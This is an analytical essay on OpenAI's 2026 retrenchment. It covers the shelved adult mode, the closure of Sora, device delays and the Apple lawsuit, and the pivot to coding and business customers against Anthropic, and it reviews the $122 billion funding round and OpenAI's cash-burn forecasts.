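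OpenAI reportedly shelved its erotic version of ChatGPT for reasons that had little to do with compute. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) first describes a technical problem. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers found it hard to reverse that training selectively. When they used data that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out.

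OpenAI's advisers on well-being unanimously opposed adult mode, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. They feared that users would form unhealthy emotional attachments to the chatbot, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". The company already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. The family of Adam Raine, who filed one of the suits, say the 16-year-old discussed suicide methods with the chatbot more than 200 times.

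Keeping children out was another difficulty. OpenAI planned to use software to estimate users' ages instead of checking everyone's identity documents. The Decoder reported that the software mistook about 12% of minors for adults. At that rate, about 12 million of the roughly 100 million weekly users under 18 would get through. The Next Web gave an error rate of about 10% but applied it to users in general, so the two figures may measure different things.

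Some employees questioned whether erotica served OpenAI's mission, and some investors thought the likely income didn't justify the risk to the company's reputation. The Next Web suggested that the investors' objection may have been decisive. The timing gives that view some support, because OpenAI had only delayed the feature after the advisers objected. By late March, the company was trying to attract business customers and complete a funding round, and had just listed the lawsuits over users' deaths among its main risks in a document for investors. But the safety and commercial objections overlap, because a chatbot that harmed a child would also bring lawsuits and drive away customers.

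OpenAI said it wanted to study the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments before deciding on adult mode. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), in Portuguese, reported that the feature still had no release date and that ChatGPT's limits on erotic content still applied. OpenAI had discussed cancelling adult mode but has not ruled it out.

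### The hardware device was already late

OpenAI bought the hardware start-up of Jony Ive, the former Apple designer, for $6.5 billion in May 2025 and promised a "family" of AI devices. The first device was already behind schedule before OpenAI changed strategy in March. In a February court filing, OpenAI said it would not ship a device before the end of February 2027, later than it had previously indicated, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's first AI device won't arrive until 2027*. The filing came from a trademark dispute with an audio company called iyO, and OpenAI also said it would not use the name "io" for its devices.

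By August, Bloomberg's reporters had a detailed description of OpenAI's first device, summarised in TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026). The device would be a portable, battery-powered speaker about the size of a hockey puck, with cameras, lights that show when it is listening and parts that move when it responds. Bloomberg expected it to cost $300 to $400 and go on sale in 2027. OpenAI had meanwhile started selling a $230 keypad for controlling Codex, a much simpler device that suited the new strategy far better than a home speaker.

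Tony Fadell, who helped create the iPod and the iPhone, offered one reason for OpenAI to keep spending on a device. He told Edwards (2026), in *Sam Altman needs Jony Ive to create a physical AI device*, that a chatbot gives better answers when it knows more about the user's surroundings, but that Apple's privacy rules stop OpenAI from collecting that information through an iPhone. A device with its own microphones and cameras would get around the restriction. Fadell was speaking as an outsider, but if he is right, the device would also be a way to improve ChatGPT, and OpenAI would have less reason to see it as a distraction.

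Apple became a more direct obstacle in July, when it sued OpenAI for allegedly using stolen trade secrets to speed up its work on devices. The complaint also named two former Apple employees, including OpenAI's chief hardware officer, Tang Yew Tan, according to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026). Apple alleged, among other things, that OpenAI had misled a manufacturer into using Apple's confidential metal-finishing method. In *Apple is getting this wrong*, OpenAI replied that it neither had nor wanted Apple's secrets.

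In October the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction (Claims Journal, *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker*, 2026). OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to have forensic copies made of 14 employees' devices (Levytam, *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*, 2026). An order against using particular secrets would not stop OpenAI from selling a speaker, but it could cause further delay if the design depends on any of them.

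In July, OpenAI still planned to unveil the device in 2026 and release it in 2027, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI hardware timeline reportedly unchanged after Apple trade secret theft lawsuit* (2026). The company had apparently not shown the device when Edwards's article appeared on 26 November, and Fadell could only guess at its form.

### Robotics gained from the cuts

OpenAI's early researchers built a robotic hand that solved a Rubik's Cube, but the company later closed its robotics division. It resumed robotics work in January 2025. According to Rumage, Business Insider reported about a year later that around 100 people were collecting data to teach a robotic arm household tasks, such as folding laundry and putting bread in a toaster.

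OpenAI said in March that it would move resources to robotics and software agents, and it redirected Sora's research team to the same work. Robotics research was expensive and far from earning money, so a strict version of the new strategy would have made it one of the first candidates for cuts. The company was evidently willing to keep funding distant projects it considered important enough. No major robot product seems to have followed by December, so it is too early to judge the choice.

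### Health, Pulse and the jobs platform

The evidence on these three projects is thinner. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, having bought the company Torch Health to help build it. Users could connect their medical records and data from apps such as Apple Health and MyFitnessPal, so that ChatGPT could use them when answering questions about symptoms or test results. Rumage still listed ChatGPT Health as active in April, a month after Simo's warning.

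Pulse, which dates from autumn 2025, gives ChatGPT users updates they haven't asked for, based on their earlier conversations. Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025) described it as a kind of dashboard and one of several steps towards making ChatGPT a platform. Pulse isn't in Rumage's list of side projects, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced its closure. It may have lost staff or chips, but there is no good reason to count it as a cut.

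The status of the jobs platform is less clear. OpenAI announced it in September 2025 to match employers with people who knew how to use AI, with a section for local businesses and governments. A spokesperson said it could be ready by mid-2026, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI does not appear to have launched or cancelled it by then.

OpenAI did deliver part of the same plan by launching its first certification courses, after promising to certify the AI skills of 10 million Americans by 2030. In *Testimony of Chaya Nayak* (2026), given to a congressional committee in January, Nayak described herself as head of certifications and the jobs platform. By November, she was leading OpenAI's work on payments. Her move is weak evidence that the jobs platform had become less urgent, since somebody else may have taken it over.

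### A talk show and new consumer products

In early April, weeks after telling staff to avoid side quests, Simo announced that OpenAI had bought TBPN, a technology talk show. Its hosts, John Coogan and Jordi Hays, broadcast live for three hours every weekday and have interviewed many of the industry's chief executives. TBPN's staff would report to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, though TBPN said it could still choose its own guests and subjects. Simo also wanted TBPN's team to help OpenAI explain AI to the public.

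OpenAI's purchase of TBPN, a talk show, conflicts more with Simo's message about distraction than with the need to save chips. It took money and some of the executives' attention, and it is hard to see how a talk show helps a company concentrate on coding and business software. But TBPN needs very little compute, and its staff were not engineers whom OpenAI could have moved to Codex. Simo went on medical leave almost immediately after the purchase, and Brockman took over the product teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons*. By July, Simo had left the company.

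OpenAI also kept releasing consumer products. On 18 August it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which it planned to give automatically to every user it identified as under 18. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT for Teens* that this version avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that the chatbot has feelings. ChatGPT Wallet followed in November.

Like adult mode, the teenagers' version of ChatGPT depends on OpenAI's ability to estimate ages, but errors in the teenagers' version do less harm. An adult mistaken for a teenager gets a more restricted chatbot, and a teenager mistaken for an adult gets ordinary ChatGPT, which still limits erotic content. With adult mode, mistaking a child for an adult could have given the child access to sexual conversations. OpenAI therefore had reason to release the teenagers' version and hold back adult mode, even though both were for consumers and neither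 required a costly new kind of model like Sora's.

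## Why did OpenAI turn to coding and business customers?

OpenAI's leaders turned to coding and business customers because Anthropic was quickly winning those customers and OpenAI lacked the chips to pursue everything it had started. The evidence for Anthropic's gains is strong. The argument also depends on coding earning more per chip than OpenAI's other products, which is harder to show.

### The "code red" of December 2025

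In March 2026, OpenAI's leaders told staff to focus for the second time in four months. The first time was on 1 December 2025, when Altman declared a "code red" in a memo calling for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025).

At the time, the threat came from Google, which had released its Gemini 3 model two weeks earlier. Goldman (2025) wrote in *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* that the model scored well on tests of reasoning, mathematics and code, and Gemini had reached 650 million monthly users in October. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Its lead was larger than the difference between those numbers, because Google's total included people who opened Gemini only once a month.

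Altman delayed other projects so that more people could work on ChatGPT. The delayed projects included advertising, Pulse, and agents for health care and shopping, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The delays were short, and OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health in January and began showing ads in February.

Simo wanted to win business customers from Anthropic in March, but OpenAI was already courting them in December, while Altman was defending a consumer product against Google. Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, told a conference on 9 December that a code red was refreshing for a company "doing a bazillion things", as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to focus*. He also said that OpenAI offered businesses ChatGPT for employees and the API for developers but little in between, such as a coding assistant that employees could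 direct and that could draw on their company's code.

OpenAI also hired Denise Dresser, who had run the workplace messaging company Slack, as its chief revenue officer. Simo therefore prioritized an existing plan in her address.

### Simo's address to staff

At a company-wide meeting in the week before 16 March, Simo told staff, "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," and said OpenAI had to "nail" productivity, particularly for businesses. She called Anthropic's success a "wake-up call" and said OpenAI was acting as if it were in another code red, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy to focus on coding tools*. The Information also reported the substance of her remarks from its own sources.

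She said OpenAI would make ChatGPT a productivity tool and turn its existing customers into "high-compute users", according to CNBC's partial transcript as relayed by PYMNTS. Although OpenAI was short of chips, encouraging heavier use makes sense if those users pay. Somebody who asks for a recipe probably pays nothing, while somebody who has an agent build a financial model uses far more compute but may have an employer willing to pay for it.

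Altman and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, were reviewing which projects to give lower priority. When the Journal's report came out, about a week before OpenAI announced the end of Sora, the company reportedly still planned to add video generation to ChatGPT.

Simo moved to a part-time advisory role in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI’s number two job*), so she did not stay to carry out the strategy.

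### The argument for taking chips away from video

Greg Brockman gave a fuller explanation after Sora's closure in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz. He said OpenAI did not have enough compute for even its two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that could carry out hard tasks.

Video was also harder to combine with the rest of OpenAI's work. Brockman called Sora's models "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT models behind ChatGPT and Codex. A better GPT model can improve chat, coding and office work at once, while OpenAI had to train and improve Sora separately. This explains why the company kept ChatGPT's image generator, which is built on GPT technology.

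The argument for moving chips from video to coding has four steps:

1. OpenAI has less compute than its products and researchers could use.
2. Coding and business customers pay more for each unit of compute than video users do.
3. Rivals are winning those customers, and OpenAI may find it hard to win them back later.
4. Using compute for video therefore has a high opportunity cost.

An opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that a choice rules out. It can be much larger than the loss in a company's accounts. The table uses invented numbers for a company that has committed to paying $1.5 million a month for a group of chips.

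| Invented example, $ million a month | Keep the video app | Move the chips to coding, with customers waiting | Move the chips to coding, with no customers waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Cost of chips | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Profit or loss | −1.0 | +2.5 | −1.5 |

The video app loses $1 million a month, but closing it improves the company's result by $3.5 million if coding customers are waiting to use its chips. The company would gain from the switch even if the app made a small profit. If no customers were waiting, closing the app would leave the chips idle and make the loss worse. The argument therefore depends on a shortage of compute and on customers who will pay for it.

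### Was compute scarce, and did coding pay better?

There is good evidence that OpenAI was short of compute. Friar, Altman and Brockman all described the shortage, although executives who are raising money have a reason to say that demand exceeds supply. Current and former employees told the Journal that managers often moved compute between teams at short notice. OpenAI also cut the free allowance in the Sora app a few months after launch, when it would have wanted to keep new users happy.

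Closing Sora could relieve only a small part of this shortage, but the argument still holds if other work would have made better use of its chips.

There is much less evidence that coding and business customers pay more per unit of compute. OpenAI doesn't publish each product's revenue per chip. In Tech Brew's *OpenAI’s new main quest is an old one*, Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said that businesses offer larger and more predictable revenue and that the return on coding tools is clearer. Mitch Ashley of the Futurum Group, another research firm, argued that consumer AI was quickly becoming a commodity, a product that differs little between sellers. Both are informed opinions, but neither analyst gave measurements.

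OpenAI's published totals suggest that it earns more from each business user than from each consumer. Business customers supplied a little over $800 million of its $2 billion in revenue in March. The company had counted more than nine million business users in February, which works out to roughly $90 a month each. The remaining $1.2 billion comes to about $24 a month for each consumer subscriber, or $1.30 for each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. The $90 is probably too high for a typical office worker's subscription, because business revenue presumably includes companies' API bills.

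Higher revenue per user also doesn't necessarily mean higher revenue per chip, because an agent that works on a program for an hour uses far more compute than a chatbot that answers a question. If the customer pays a flat monthly price, heavier use raises OpenAI's costs without adding revenue.

A rough comparison is enough for Sora, because purchases in the app covered only a tiny part of its running costs. Most paid coding work would probably have earned more from the same chips, even if some subscription revenue is also attributed to Sora. The second step of the argument is therefore reasonable when coding is compared with Sora, but unproven when it is compared with ordinary ChatGPT subscriptions, which OpenAI kept.

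### How quickly was Anthropic growing?

In February, Anthropic (2026) reported annualised revenue of $14 billion, which had grown more than tenfold in each of the previous three years. More than 500 customers were spending over $1 million a year, up from a dozen two years earlier. Claude Code, the coding agent Anthropic released to the public in May 2025, accounted for $2.5 billion of the revenue, more than double the figure at the start of 2026. In January, Anthropic had added Cowork, which applies Claude Code's abilities to other office work.

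*OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the company's annualised revenue at $19 billion in early March and said $6 billion of it had come in February. The $19 billion was about four fifths of OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of March. Anthropic had reached that level with few distractions and had stayed out of image, audio and video generation. The revenue figures are Anthropic's own, and it published the February ones to announce a funding round, but outside data show the same trend.

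The most detailed outside data come from Ramp, which sells expense-management software. Each month it counts how many of its customers pay each AI company by card or invoice. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* reported that nearly one in four customers paid Anthropic in February, up from one in 25 a year earlier. OpenAI's share fell by 1.5 percentage points that month, the largest monthly fall Ramp had recorded for any AI company. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* showed the gap between the two companies narrowing again, and its *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reported that Anthropic had taken the lead. The April 2025 figures in the table come from VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption*.

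| Share of Ramp's business customers paying for each | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | under 8% | about 32% |
| February 2026 | 24.4% | about 35% |
| March 2026 | 30.6% | 35.2% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |

OpenAI's share was almost the same in April 2026 as a year earlier, though it had risen and fallen in between. Anthropic's growth therefore seems to have come largely from businesses that were buying AI for the first time or adding a second supplier. OpenAI's main problem was losing the competition for new spending. VentureBeat reported that by February Anthropic was winning about 70% of head-to-head contests.

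Another measure from Ramp looked worse for OpenAI. Kahn reported that the company's share of businesses' chatbot invoices fell from almost 90% to about 35% in the year to February, while Anthropic's rose from just over 10% to more than 60%.

Ramp gets publicity from its index but has no obvious reason to favour Anthropic, and OpenAI names it as a Codex customer. A bigger problem is that Ramp's customers are not a random sample of businesses. OpenAI, which has an interest in dismissing the results, likened relying on them to judging the world lemon market from a child's lemonade stand. Evans (2026), a technology analyst who quoted the remark, had already raised the same concern. The index also understates Google's position, because many businesses get Gemini as part of Google's office software.

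Another widely repeated estimate gave Anthropic 40% of the business market and OpenAI 27%. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pivots to coding and enterprise as market share declines* (2026) includes it without a source. The estimate probably comes from Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns shares in Anthropic and so benefits if Anthropic appears to be winning. Ramp's figures are better evidence because they record actual payments.

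### Codex was already growing

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was gaining users before Simo's address. In early March it had more than 1.6 million weekly users, over three times as many as before OpenAI released a new model for it a month earlier. The text it processed each week had grown fivefold, so the average user was giving it more work. It had more than two million weekly users by mid-March, according to Quartz's *OpenAI is refocusing on coding tools and enterprise customers*, and more than five million by June, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026).

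OpenAI was also designing its main models with this work in mind. GPT-5.4, released in early March, was its first general-purpose model built to work across several programs on a computer, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Pivoting to a Focus on Business and Productivity Only*.

All the Codex figures come from OpenAI and count anyone who used it at least once in a week, whether or not they paid extra for it. But they suggest that customers were waiting for the compute OpenAI moved to coding, which must be true for the argument to hold.

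### The case for keeping consumer experiments

In 2025, Altman had defended OpenAI's range of products by comparing it to "betting on a series of startups". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, he argued that most people would want a single AI service useful across their whole lives. That would require links to other companies' products as well as a good chatbot.

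Evans explained the side projects in more commercial terms, as attempts to find something more durable than a commodity model. If several companies sell models of similar quality, customers can switch and prices will fall. A social network, a shopping service or a device might give people a reason to stay. Dropping such projects would make OpenAI more dependent on selling what Anthropic and Google also sell.

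A small experiment can be worth running even if it will probably fail. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company spends $100 million on each of ten products. If nine earn nothing and the tenth earns $5 billion, the company still makes a $4 billion profit. Investors would call each product an option, because the company pays a modest sum for the chance to invest more later if the idea works.

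ChatGPT itself began outside OpenAI's existing business. The company had sold an API to developers and businesses since 2020 and launched its first coding tool in 2021. It then released ChatGPT as a free research preview, and the chatbot was far more successful than expected. If OpenAI had told staff in 2022 to work only on products for developers and businesses, ChatGPT might not have been released.

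This argument supports trying Sora more strongly than keeping it. An option is valuable while it costs little and its result is uncertain. By March 2026, Sora's use had been falling for months, and continuing meant paying to train a new model. The argument applies better to shopping, which needed little extra compute, and OpenAI did keep working on product discovery.

The Information noted that OpenAI's competitors xAI and Google pressed ahead with video while OpenAI was cutting projects that used many servers. Google can fund video from its other businesses, so its decision doesn't show that OpenAI could have afforded to do the same. Brockman accepted that OpenAI might "absolutely" miss something by concentrating on its GPT models.

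The new strategy also took OpenAI into the strongest market of its rival Anthropic, which already had a popular coding agent, an office product and hundreds of large customers. Brockman warned against fixating on competitors, because by the time a company reaches their position "they'll already have moved". But Anthropic's rise shows how quickly businesses will adopt a different supplier, since OpenAI had led by a wide margin a year earlier.

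### Was the problem compute or management?

Some of OpenAI's difficulties were organizational and had little to do with a shortage of chips. Employees told the Journal that the company had too many projects and that its direction was sometimes hard to follow. The Sora team was part of the research department even though it ran one of OpenAI's best-known consumer products. Martin Peers, a columnist for The Information, called OpenAI's management "somewhat chaotic". Simo said that fragmentation had made it harder to reach the quality the company wanted, Rumage reported.

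Brockman's account of why OpenAI fell behind in coding also points to management as a cause. He said its models had done very well in programming competitions, but the company had not worked hard enough on making them useful with the messy code of real businesses. More chips would have helped with the training, but only after somebody had decided that the problem mattered. A team began to fix the problem in mid-2025, and Brockman believed that OpenAI had since caught up.

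According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026), Altman told TIME in August that OpenAI had made "missteps" in product direction and had fallen behind in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model.

Poor focus explains more of the cuts than scarce compute does. Instant Checkout used very little compute, and merging Atlas into ChatGPT mainly spared staff from building and maintaining separate products. A larger workforce would not have settled which projects mattered most, though OpenAI could hire more staff. The Financial Times reported in March that the company planned to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year.

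For Sora, the two explanations are compatible. The chip shortage forced OpenAI to choose between video and other work, and its managers put off the choice. Altman declared a code red in December, when compute was already scarce, yet OpenAI announced its Sora agreement with Disney the same month. It closed Sora only after Anthropic's growth had made the delay more damaging.

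## How did the cuts fit the March 2026 funding round and the path to profit?

Closing Sora saved very little compared with OpenAI's losses, and investors had promised 90% of the $122 billion March funding round before the company withdrew Sora or ChatGPT checkout. If the cuts helped OpenAI financially, they did so mainly by freeing compute for work that earned more.

### Where the $122 billion came from

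OpenAI announced most of the round on 27 February. *Scaling AI for everyone* (OpenAI, 2026) reported $110 billion of new investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, and said the company expected financial investors to join them. The deal valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new investment.

The investors who joined OpenAI's funding round in March bought in at February's valuation of $730 billion. The $852 billion valuation that OpenAI announced on 31 March is a "post-money" figure, which includes the $122 billion of new investment. OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout and closed Sora between the two dates, but neither decision raised the price at which investors bought in.

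The last $12 billion came from Microsoft, investment firms such as Andreessen Horowitz and Abu Dhabi's MGX, and individuals. OpenAI raised more than $3 billion from individuals through banks, which it had never done before. It also had an unused credit line of about $4.7 billion.

| Investor | Commitment | When payment was due |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50 billion | $15 billion on 31 March; $35 billion after a listing or an undisclosed milestone |
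| SoftBank | $30 billion | $10 billion each on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October |
| Nvidia | $30 billion | Reportedly in three instalments |
| Others | about $12 billion | Not published |

### How much of the money had arrived?

OpenAI described the $122 billion as "committed capital". A commitment is a contract to buy shares, often at a later date, and OpenAI can't spend the money until the investor pays. If Nvidia paid a third of its share at the start and the smaller investors paid in full, OpenAI received about $47 billion, less than 40% of the total, around the time the round closed.

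SoftBank borrowed the first $10 billion of its follow-on investment in OpenAI on the day it paid, according to its *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). It did the same for its July payment.

Amazon's terms were the most complicated. According to its *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing to the US securities regulator, Amazon could buy the remaining $35 billion of shares at any time, but had to buy them if OpenAI listed in the United States or met certain milestones. If neither happened by the end of 2028, the obligation would lapse. The price was the same as for the first $15 billion, about $688 a share, even if Amazon bought after a listing.

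Amazon kept the milestones secret. Two days before the deal, The Information reported that one possible condition was reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work, according to Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026). Sam Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was not making "new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". GeekWire thought this ruled out the condition, but Altman was talking about deals that end at AGI, not payments that fall due then.

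Amazon paid early. It invested $13.7 billion between April and June and the last $21.3 billion by 31 July, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. OpenAI had not listed its shares, and Amazon did not say why it had paid.

Some of the money will go back to the investors as payment for computing. OpenAI already had a $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business and agreed to expand it by $100 billion over eight years, twice the amount Amazon was investing. It also agreed to use 5 gigawatts of computing capacity built on Nvidia's next generation of chips, more than two and a half times the capacity it had in 2025.

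### What did OpenAI's finances look like in March?

OpenAI's claim of $2 billion in monthly revenue is close to the figure from the research firm Sacra, which puts revenue at $5.7 billion for the first three months of 2026, or $1.9 billion a month.

The size of the company's losses depends on the measure:

- **Operating loss.** In 2025 this was $20.92 billion, in the audited accounts that leaked in June 2026.
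- **Net loss.** The same accounts show a loss of $38.53 billion after financing and other items. Zitron noted that it included a $41.55 billion charge for changes in the value of investors' rights to shares. OpenAI did not pay that sum to anybody.
- **Cash burn.** This is the amount by which cash going out exceeds cash coming in. It was about $8 billion in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*.

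Cash burn can be much lower than the operating loss because some costs don't require immediate payment. For example, OpenAI still owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of 2025. The operating loss was almost $21 billion even without the one-off accounting charge, so TechSpot was wrong to describe $8 billion as the loss without that charge.

OpenAI expected to burn far more cash before its cash flow turned positive. The forecasts below, in billions of dollars, come from internal documents that Muppidi and Palazzolo reported on for The Information in February, in *OpenAI Boosts Revenue Forecasts, Predicts $111 Billion More Cash Burn Through 2030*. The Decoder published the yearly figures.

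| Cash flow in | Forecast in early 2025 | Forecast in autumn 2025 | Forecast in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | −8 | −17 | −25 |
| 2027 | −20 | −35 | −57 |
| 2028 | −11 | −47 | −85 |
| 2029 | +12 | −8 | −51 |
| 2030 | +41 | +38 | +39 |

As of March 2026, OpenAI expected 2030 to be its first year of positive cash flow. TechSpot reported that the company had also told investors it hoped to be profitable by that year, though accounting profit is a different measure from cash flow. Anthropic was aiming to break even as early as 2028.

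OpenAI expected to burn $218 billion between 2026 and 2029. It had between $25 billion and $40 billion in cash at the end of 2025, depending on the source. Even with the whole $122 billion from the largest funding round in its history, it would run out of money towards the end of 2028. In November 2025, the bank HSBC similarly estimated that OpenAI would be $207 billion short of the funding it needed by 2030, according to Fortune (2025).

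The forecast for 2030 depended on OpenAI's revenue growing to more than twenty times its 2025 level. The company expected revenue of more than $280 billion in 2030, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026). It also planned to spend about $600 billion on compute by then, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Plans $600 Billion Spend on Compute through 2030* (2026). The documents seen by The Information put the cost of training and running models higher, at $665 billion, about two thirds of it for training.

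### Did closing Sora bring profit any closer?

At the reported $1 million a day, Sora was losing about $365 million a year. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) instead repeated Forbes's estimate that the videos cost $15 million a day. The table shows how much the choice of figure matters.

| | $1 million a day | $15 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| Over a year | $365 million | $5.5 billion |
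| Compared with annualised revenue of $24 billion | 1.5% | 23% |
| Compared with the 2025 operating loss | 1.7% | 26% |
| Compared with the cash burn forecast for 2026 | 1.5% | 22% |

Closing Sora would be one of the most important financial decisions OpenAI could make if the higher figure were right, but that figure is implausible for Sora's last months. At the lower figure, closing Sora would save in a year about as much cash as OpenAI expected to burn every five days in 2026.

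OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training in 2026. The cancelled video model's budget is not public, but even if it had been a hypothetical $1 billion, dropping the model would have cut planned training spending by only about 3%.

Withdrawing Instant Checkout, which used little compute, saved even less. The cuts were much too small to determine whether OpenAI would make money in 2030, which depends mainly on how fast revenue grows and how much the company spends on training. OpenAI's cash forecast also worsened after the cuts. The February forecasts add up to a cash burn of $179 billion for 2026 to 2030, and by September OpenAI was projecting $278 billion for the same years, according to a Financial Times report cited by Sacra.

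### Saving cash or moving chips?

OpenAI rents much of its computing capacity on long contracts, so it would still have to pay for many of Sora's chips after closing the app. It reportedly moved the chips to Spud, its next model. Futurism's *Slopped Out* quotes a spokesperson who told the Journal that a "disciplined focus on where we apply that compute" would help OpenAI serve businesses and developers.

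The $365 million was therefore probably not a cash saving, though cutting Sora may have saved money indirectly. In 2025 demand exceeded OpenAI's expectations, and it had to buy extra capacity at short notice for higher prices. Reusing Sora's chips reduced the capacity it had to find elsewhere.

Sora's chips could bring in roughly $545 million in revenue a year if Sora's whole loss was the cost of chips and OpenAI used them for work with an average margin. OpenAI's adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing its products, was 33% in 2025, so each dollar of those costs came with about $1.50 in revenue.

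That is more than the $365 million OpenAI could have saved by giving up the chips, but it is only 2.3% of annualised revenue. Coding might do better or worse than the average. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, had recently passed $1 billion in annualised revenue, according to an analysis published by Fudan University, though that was less than half of what Claude Code earned.

Closing Sora could give OpenAI a small amount of extra compute within weeks, faster than the funding round could provide it. Nvidia's next-generation systems would eventually give the company far more capacity than Sora had used, but in February it was still running on earlier systems.

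The strongest financial case for the cuts is that they could help OpenAI win business customers from Anthropic. OpenAI's February forecast had revenue from selling ChatGPT to businesses growing from $2 billion in 2025 to $70 billion in 2030. Winning even a small part of that business from Anthropic would be worth far more than Sora had been losing. But this benefit depends on how well OpenAI used the chips and staff time the cuts freed, and nobody could measure it in March.

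### Did the cuts give investors a simpler story?

In the March 2026 funding round, OpenAI had to explain to investors how it would earn their money back. Keeping Sora and ChatGPT checkout would have made that harder, because Sora was losing users and checkout had few sales.

OpenAI's announcement of the round on 31 March gives some support to this idea. OpenAI described a "flywheel" in which more compute leads to better models, better products and more revenue, which pays for more compute. This account included ChatGPT, Codex and the API, but the announcement did not mention Sora. OpenAI presented the superapp as a way to turn people who use ChatGPT at home into customers at work, and promised more revenue from each unit of compute.

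OpenAI still presented itself as more than a coding and business company. In the same announcement, it listed health, scientific discovery and commerce among the areas it had expanded into, a week after confirming its withdrawal from checkout. Its February forecast put consumer revenue at about $150 billion in 2030, more than half of the total, and revenue from hardware and other new products at only $15 billion. Investors were still betting mainly on ChatGPT's huge audience, and OpenAI could drop its side projects without giving up much of the revenue it had forecast.

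The evidence that OpenAI made the cuts to please investors is circumstantial. Field listed sceptical investors among the reasons for Sora's closure and wrote that OpenAI was trying to appease them, but quoted no investor who had objected to the app. Some investors had reportedly objected to adult mode, which makes it plausible that they also complained about Sora, but no published account shows they did.

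### Could investors have demanded the cuts?

The order of events makes it unlikely that OpenAI had promised these cuts to its three largest investors. Amazon signed its agreement on 27 February, the day OpenAI announced the $110 billion investment. OpenAI began withdrawing Instant Checkout the following week and announced the end of Sora almost four weeks later. In between, it released new Sora features and was reportedly still planning to put video into ChatGPT, which it probably would not have done if it had already promised to close Sora.

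Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank could have asked for cuts before they signed, since Bloomberg reported that the deal had been in the works for months. They also had some influence afterwards, because most of their money was still to come. But the conditions Amazon published for the $35 billion cover matters such as regulatory approval, bankruptcy and a sale of OpenAI, and none mentions Sora or shopping. Amazon removed several other conditions from the published contract, including some about its commercial agreements with OpenAI, so a secret condition about the cuts is possible, though there is no evidence of one.

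If OpenAI timed the announcement of Sora's closure for investors, it more likely had the smaller ones in mind. Bloomberg reported that day that the company was still "nearing a deal" for the last $10 billion, so OpenAI had a reason to look disciplined that week.

These investors still had little power to force OpenAI to change its strategy. Their $10 billion was about 8% of the round, and OpenAI could have closed it without them. OpenAI had said publicly in February that more investors would join, so their arrival did not depend on a new strategy, and they paid the price set before the cuts.

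OpenAI's need to attract future investors explains the cuts more convincingly than any demand from investors in the March round. The company's forecasts showed that it would need more money before 2030. The Decoder's *OpenAI expands its record funding round to over $120 billion* suggested that the March round could be the last private one before a stock-market listing. If so, OpenAI would next have to persuade public investors, who can read audited accounts and sell their shares on any trading day.

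### What did OpenAI say about a listing?

OpenAI was preparing for a possible stock market listing well before it closed Sora. Reuters reported on 20 February that the company was preparing for a listing that could value it at up to $1 trillion. A week later Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was "open to going public at the right time". CFO Dive reported in March that the company had also hired a chief accounting officer and a business finance officer.

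Friar said OpenAI needed to be "public-company capable" and called this "good hygiene", according to remarks from Bloomberg in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Explosive Growth Fuels Record-Breaking $122B Investment Round* (2026). She also said a public listing could help a company build trust.

None of these statements connects a listing with Sora or Instant Checkout, but journalists did. Axios, for example, wrote that OpenAI's unprofitable consumer products were "bound to be the first heads to roll" ahead of a potential listing. OpenAI had not announced a decision to list or a date.

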